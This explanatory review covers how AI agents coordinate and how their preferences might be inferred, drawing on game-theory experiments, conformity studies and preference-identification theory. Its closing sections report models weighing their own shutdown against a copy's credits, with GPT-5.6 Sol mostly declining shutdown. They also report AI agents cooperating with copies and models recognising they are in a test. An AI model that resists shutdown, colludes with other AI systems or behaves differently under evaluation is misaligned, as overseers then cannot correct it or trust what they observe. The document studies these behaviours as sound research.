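Investors in a fund can all be better off if they leave their money in, but each may withdraw out of fear that the others will. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, a preliminary paper, compared how Q-learners and language models behave in this situation. A fund has 50 shares, and 30 investors with one share each decide whether to withdraw now for 1 point or wait. If n of them withdraw, an investor that waits earns

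2θ × [50 − n(1 + λ)]/(50 − n)

on average. Here θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1, and λ is the extra cost of selling the fund's assets early. With θ at 0.7 and λ at 0.25, an investor that waits earns 1.4 points if everyone else waits too, but only about 0.92 if all the others withdraw. Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria. With this λ, the same is true whenever θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76.

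In a fund that held company shares, the Q-learners consistently coordinated on the risk-dominant action. With λ at 0.25, that action is to withdraw when θ is below about 0.56. When θ was between 0.5 and 0.56, they therefore gave up a higher payoff that was available to all of them.

A fund that held bonds gave investors the same average return, but it paid in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who waited. The Q-learners now withdrew even at values of θ where waiting would have been better whatever the others did. When θ was between 0.8 and 0.9, some withdrew and others waited.

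Anand and colleagues found similar behaviour in a Q-learner that was the only active investor, so most of the effect must come from the way the algorithm learns from risky rewards rather than from panic about other investors. An estimate that gives a lot of weight to recent payoffs drops sharply after a payoff of zero, and the learner then withdraws and stops collecting evidence about waiting. As with the high prices, the behaviour was largely a failure to learn what another choice would earn.

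The language models, OpenAI's 4o-mini and o3-mini, behaved much the same with either kind of fund. When selling assets early was cheap, o3-mini switched from withdrawing to waiting at a θ of about 0.51, very close to the risk-dominant threshold. When selling early was expensive, both models failed to coordinate over a range of intermediate values of θ.

Anand and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, as opposed to trial and error. However, the prompts gave the language models the payoff formula, the number of investors and the values of θ and λ, while the Q-learners had to discover the payoffs from noisy results. The language models could therefore calculate the average return instead of having to learn it from a run of zeros. Both models are also old, and they may have recognised a standard problem from economics textbooks. A fairer comparison would give the language models only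 a record of past payoffs, or show the Q-learners what the other choice would have earned.

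## Whether a reflexive preference can be verified in a learned system

An agent has a reflexive preference if it prefers to follow a pattern on condition that others follow it and have the same conditional preference. Researchers could test for this by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the agent responds as the preference requires or as a simpler explanation predicts. A similar intervention, forcing a seller to cut its price, revealed more about why prices stayed high than watching the sellers did.

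### What each explanation predicts

An agent that has matched on F in all its recent rounds may have a reflexive preference, or it may be copying whichever letter appears most often in its record. Its training data may also have given it and its partners a shared prior in favour of F. Or it may have a fixed habit, because it learned to play F with earlier partners and has stopped learning. The table shows how the agent would behave if each of these were the whole explanation. This is an original analysis based on the definitions, not a summary of published results.

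| Change | Reflexive preference | Copying of frequencies | Shared prior | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its partners switch to J | Switches once it expects them to stay on J | Switches once J is more common in its record | Stays on F | Stays on F |
| Matching stops earning points | Stops trying to match | Keeps copying | Stays on F | Stays on F |
| It hears that its next partner will play J | Plays J at once | Plays F until J is more common in its record | Stays on F | Stays on F |
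| It learns what its partner expects of it | Follows F only if the partner does so on the same terms | No change | No change | No change |
| It can pay to bring a deviator back to F | Pays if a match is worth the cost | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

A shared prior and a fixed habit lead to the same behaviour in every row, so these changes can't separate them. We can tell them apart by repeating the training, because agents with a shared prior would favour F in every run, while agents with fixed habits would favour F in some runs and J in others.

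The payoff test assumes the agent wants points. An agent that liked agreement for its own sake would keep matching after the points stopped, just as a copier would.

Telling the agent how its next partner plays can distinguish a preference for matching from copying. If the agent is 90% confident that the partner will play J, playing J earns 85 points on average and playing F loses 35. A copier whose record contains only F would still play F. A language model might play J just because the message mentioned J, but the experimenter can avoid this by saying that the partner never plays F.

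Expectations are harder to test, because what a partner expects usually also predicts what it will do. The experimenter could remove this link by fixing the partner's choice at F and telling the agent so. The agent could then play F for a certain 100 points or sit out for 90. If it only wants to match, it plays F whether its partner is a script or another agent. An agent with a reflexive preference might give up 10 points by sitting out when the partner is a script. An agent that cares only about points therefore can't have a reflexive preference, however well it coordinates.

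An agent may spend points to correct a deviator out of ordinary self-interest. In a population of 24, it meets any particular deviator in one interaction out of 23, and it earns 150 points less from a mismatch than from a match. Spending 20 points to bring the deviator back is therefore worthwhile if the agent has at least four interactions left. Spending points in the last round would be better evidence that the agent cares about the pattern itself.

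### Which predictions experiments have checked

Experiments with committed agents have tested the first row most thoroughly. Many populations adopted the new name, which rules out a fixed habit or an unshakeable prior for those models, though they may have been copying. The two SILICA models that never switched are less informative, because even with 40% of the population committed, an agent encountered the old name more than half the time and was right to keep it.

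For the second row, the evidence favours copying or a shared prior. Tanaka's agents agreed without any reward, and SILICA's agents apparently still agreed when agreement lost them points. Agents in the naming-game experiments were never told to expect a different kind of partner. Hayler and colleagues showed that information about a partner can change a model's choice before any play, but they told GPT-5.2 what its partner was, not what the partner would do.

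The question in the last row remains open. Köster's berry-eating agents punished taboo-breakers, but the researchers rewarded the agents for punishing. The sellers that responded to a price cut also responded to a price rise, so their response isn't good evidence that they wanted to restore the old price.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, came closest to testing the effect of other agents' expectations. They asked six models to vote in a meeting of 20 people on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave each model a private preference for one fruit and reported that colleagues preferred the other. There was no right answer and no reward for agreeing.

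The researchers then changed one sentence in the prompt to say that the ballot was either secret or public. Four models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was public. This barely affected GPT-5.1, but it conformed much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Copying alone wouldn't predict either effect, because the colleagues' opinions were the same in each version.

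These models seem to respond to what others might think of them, which is closer to Bicchieri's account of a social norm than to Lewis's account of convention. But a sentence about a public ballot may instead prompt a model to imitate stories in which people give in to pressure. The experiment also provides less evidence than its 120 answers per condition suggest, because five of the six models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

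Other studies of conformity use a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had people answer an easy question after hearing others give the same wrong answer. His participants went along with the group in about 32% of the critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which repeats the test on models with seven unanimous peers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed, readily when the group's answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far away. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five.

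The models seem to copy within limits set by their priors, since an agent that only copied frequencies would follow a distant answer as readily as a close one. The effect of the number of peers is less clear. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which conformity rose with the number of unanimous peers. If priors also limit copying in naming games, a committed minority might spread a name that the model is already fairly likely to choose much more easily than one it would rarely choose.

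### Why behaviour alone can't settle what an agent prefers

Even if an agent passed every test in the table, an evaluator would still be inferring its preferences from its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences. The paper describes an agent by a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

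In a less extreme example from the F/J game, an agent's partner picks F 60% of the time, and the agent averages 40 points for F and 10 for J. If the agent picks F 80% of the time, it earns 34 on average. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures an agent's capability by where its result falls between the worst and best it could have achieved. If this agent wants to match, its capability is (34 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 80%. But the same choices also fit an agent that wants to mismatch and is bad at it, with a capability of 20%.

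Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify its preferences. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "The agent wants nothing and always acts like this" adds almost nothing to that minimum, and neither does "the agent wants to do exactly what it does". A sensible account of the agent's goals and biases is longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a few more characters, so an account with the opposite preferences is about as simple as the sensible one. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is shortest.

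Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about the agent's goals or its planner that observation can't supply. More observations wouldn't remove this need, because their proof already assumes an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Such assumptions can be very useful. Economists and machine-learning researchers usually assume that people pursue their goals well, with some random variation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that used this approach to estimate Danish car buyers' preferences from their choices under one high tax, and then predicted their choices under other taxes. If an agent acts optimally, observing it in different environments can further narrow down what it might want. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016)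 distinguishes ambiguity that comes from too few experiments, which an experimenter can remove, from ambiguity that no experiment can remove. The second kind is mostly harmless; for example, doubling all of an agent's rewards doesn't change what it prefers.

A simple model of the F/J game shows how an experiment and an assumption work together. Suppose the agent's choices follow the rule

log(probability of F / probability of J) = b + c(p − ½) + sD

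Here b is the agent's lean towards F, p is the share of F in its record, and D is how many more points it can expect from F than from J. The numbers c and s measure how strongly the agent responds to frequencies and to points. Under the usual payoffs, D is 300(p − ½). Copying and the pursuit of points therefore have the same effect, and an experimenter can measure only their combined strength, c + 300s. If mismatches earn the points instead, D changes sign and the experimenter measures c − 300s.

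Suppose the first measurement is 6 and the second is 2. Then c is 4 and 300s is 2, so the agent mostly copies but also responds somewhat to the payoffs. Its choices when p is one half give b. Two versions of the game can therefore distinguish a shared prior, copying and a response to payoffs, if the agent understands the payoffs and the rule has the right form.

The agent could still have a positive s because it wants to lose points and is bad at losing them. That is an odd description of a system trained to earn points, but rejecting it requires the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. The rule also has no term for the partner's reasons, so to detect a reflexive preference, the experimenter would have to add one and compare scripted partners with partners that follow F conditionally.

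### What agents say about their preferences

Asking an agent about its preferences may be less reliable than inferring them from its choices, even if it seems easier. A model that can describe the F/J game correctly doesn't necessarily play it that way, just as recognising an experiment didn't predict a model's behaviour in SILICA.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. It predicts that the two will diverge in language models, partly because the models learned from text written by people whose statements and choices often conflict.

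Private statements can also conflict with public ones. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, had groups of 20 language-model agents discuss policies such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts told 16 of the 20 to oppose the policy privately. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these agents didn't oppose it in the discussion. When YS removed the instruction to fit in and the claim that most people supported the policy, 52% to 92% still didn't oppose it. In another test, a speaker objected and asked whether anyone else agreed. Opposition then rose substantially in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the models, and in 48% for GPT-4o.

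These agents' private opinions would have been a poor guide to their behaviour. However, the prompt supplied those opinions, so an agent asked for its honest view may only have repeated its instructions. The scoring also counted neutral statements as conformity and relied on keywords, and its results matched human judgments in 82% of cases.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, rather than relying only on their statements. The more capable models chose more consistently, in that they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. All 20 also had similar preferences. For example, they preferred explaining concepts to giving ethical judgments, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. The models came from ten providers, so even agents from different companies can share strong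 priors, and their agreement may not come from interaction.

Other work questions whether a model has a single set of preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it, and *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports conflicting judgments from different prompts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that inconsistent choices come from several rankings inside one model rather than from random errors around one ranking. If so, an agent in the F/J game might copy in some rounds and pursue points in others, and the averages for c and s would describe neither behavior.

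The order of the options can also affect a model's choices. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several models and had to correct for them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) controls for order by asking every question with the options in both orders. If a model makes the same choice in 92% of such pairs, position can account for at most 8 percentage points of its apparent preference. Tests of conditional preferences need the same precaution, as SILICA's fixed list of names showed.

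### How training changes a model's stated reasons

A model's account of why it cooperates can change when its training rewards change. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes training Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself that read the same prompt. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

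Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with its copy. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its choice causes. Its choice can't affect the copy, so defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, which makes cooperating better. An agent that cooperates for this reason is close to having a reflexive preference, because it relies on its partner reasoning in the same way.

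The training method rewarded defection. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In a group with eight cooperators and eight defectors, cooperators scored about −0.07 and defectors about 1.07. Defectors outscored cooperators by about 1.13 points in any mixed group, although everyone would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

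The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory the correct theory in abstract discussions. On a benchmark of 130 questions about causal and evidential decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and two moved the other way.

Kimi's stated reasons therefore contained some information about how it had learned to play, but they also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether cooperating with a copy was irrational, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum whose members mostly favour cooperation, recommended irrational behaviour in this game, it never answered yes, before or after training.

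The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They used one model and chose a simple environment where the effect would be easy to observe. They expect the pressure to be weaker and less regular in more general multi-agent training. Even so, their result means that a model's explanation of its cooperation may reflect how its trainers scored the answers rather than a stable preference.

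### Looking inside the network

Bito and colleagues also looked for different motives inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the model's internal state just before it answered and calculated how this state changed when they made the ballot public, and how it changed when they told the model that its colleagues had information it lacked. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions, and they became much more similar only in the last five.

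This is consistent with the model conforming for different reasons in the two cases. But the prompts also contained different sentences, and a network would represent those differently even if they didn't affect its motives. Bito and colleagues describe their analysis as unfinished.

A more convincing experiment would change the agent's internal state directly. Researchers could look for a pattern of activity that represents "my partner will play J", induce it without changing the prompt, and see whether the agent switched to J. To verify a reflexive preference, they would also need to find a representation of the partner's reason for playing J and show that changing it altered the agent's choice.

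### Agents that read each other's code

Ordinary computer programs can sometimes prove what a partner will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. One of them, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), looks for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system is sound, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

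When two copies of DUPOC meet, each must prove that the other will find a proof about the first. This looks like an endless regress. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and academics, and around 95% expected both programs to give up and defect. In fact they cooperate if k is large enough:

1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If X had a proof short enough for the programs to find, both would find it and cooperate, which would make X true.
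3. The programs' proof system can verify this reasoning. It can therefore prove the statement "if X has a short proof, X is true".
4. According to a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about X can also prove X itself, provided that k is large enough.
5. X is therefore true, and both programs cooperate.

By the same logic, if two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect, both defect. Critch and colleagues also describe a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate, as do CIMCIC and DUPOC.

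CIMCIC and DUPOC would both cooperate with a one-line program that always cooperates, since they could easily prove that it will. So although CIMCIC sounds as if it has a reflexive preference, both programs verify only that a partner will cooperate, not that it does so conditionally. A simpler program by Moshe Tennenholtz comes closer to a reflexive preference. It cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, so it never cooperates with a program that always cooperates. However, changing a single character in the opponent's code would end the cooperation.

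Proofs of this kind don't carry over to neural networks. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to use those numbers to derive a short proof of what the model will do in a conversation. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC won't cooperate with tangled code that it can't analyse, even if that code would have cooperated. A neural network is an extreme case of such code. Its random choices are a smaller obstacle, because the argument also works for programs that cooperate with high probability. If each program cooperates 95% of the time once it has found its proof, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

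In very small games, it may be possible to verify completely how an agent responds to past partners under one wording of the prompt. A researcher could check every entry in the response tables that Flint et al. extracted from their models, and establish whether an agent always favours J when J is more common in its record. The researcher wouldn't learn anything about a reflexive preference this way, because the records don't include the partners' reasons.

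### Separating shared interests from similarity

Copies of a model may cooperate because they have the same goals, because each can predict the other, or because each values the other's success. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) proposes experiments to distinguish these reasons. It points out that public evidence about the unplanned cooperation among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 can't show which reason applied.

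Perrault and Wilder's most direct proposal is to set the copy's reward against the agent's own. An agent that values the success of its group should continue to cooperate, while one that cooperated because of shared goals should stop. They also suggest changing how useful cooperation is to the agent without changing its partner, for example by making the agent's choices public. If this changes its behaviour, the agent probably cooperates at least partly for its own benefit.

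They tried several of these designs on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model played an agent that earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round to keep running. If its balance fell below zero, it would supposedly be shut down for good. The model chose how to divide credits and tasks between itself and another model, whose description varied across prompts.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as highly as its own when the prompt called that model its "continuation" or its "fork", or said that it had different weights but similar goals. When the prompt said only that the other model had the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol valued that model's credits less than its own. Similar goals therefore seem to have mattered more than being the same model when GPT-5.6 Sol divided credits.

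When the choice was about its own shutdown, however, GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted if its "continuation" would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if its "fork" would. The two versions of the prompt differed only in that word, and both described the other model as a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol's entire context. Perrault and Wilder infer that the model has some concern for others that depends on how close they seem. But "continuation" may have suggested that the copy was the same individual, in which case GPT-5.6 Sol was acting in its own interest. Either way, it is hard to regard a preference as stable when it depends on one word.

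When its choices were public, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits and gave up more of its favourite tasks, so reputation explains part of its cooperation. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly every kind of partner, whether or not its choices were public, and accepted its own shutdown to keep the other model running. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games; Fable was more willing to let that partner be shut down.

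Perrault and Wilder also tested whether models cooperate with copies because copies are predictable. They told the models that the experiment would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative, while Fable began to favour its own copies' credits over those of other models. Only Fable behaved as if it recognised that agents making the same choices can do well together.

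The models' written reasoning explained only some of this behaviour. When GLM cooperated more because its choices were public, it usually mentioned reputation in its full reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and some changes in behaviour hardly appeared in them. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test. GLM mentioned this in 19% of its ordinary responses, but it probably recognised the test more often, because it mentioned it in only 46% of responses even when the prompt explicitly included this fact.

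Perrault and Wilder warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, because current models change their behaviour considerably depending on how a task is framed. They expect later models to have more persistent dispositions, because developers want agents that can work independently for long periods.

The same environment could test for a reflexive preference with one more pair of descriptions. One would describe a model that always shares its credits, and the other a model that shares them only with models that share on the same terms. If the agent had already agreed to share, both partners would give it the same number of credits. An agent with only a conditional preference would treat the two alike, while one with a reflexive preference would give up some credits to be paired with the second partner.
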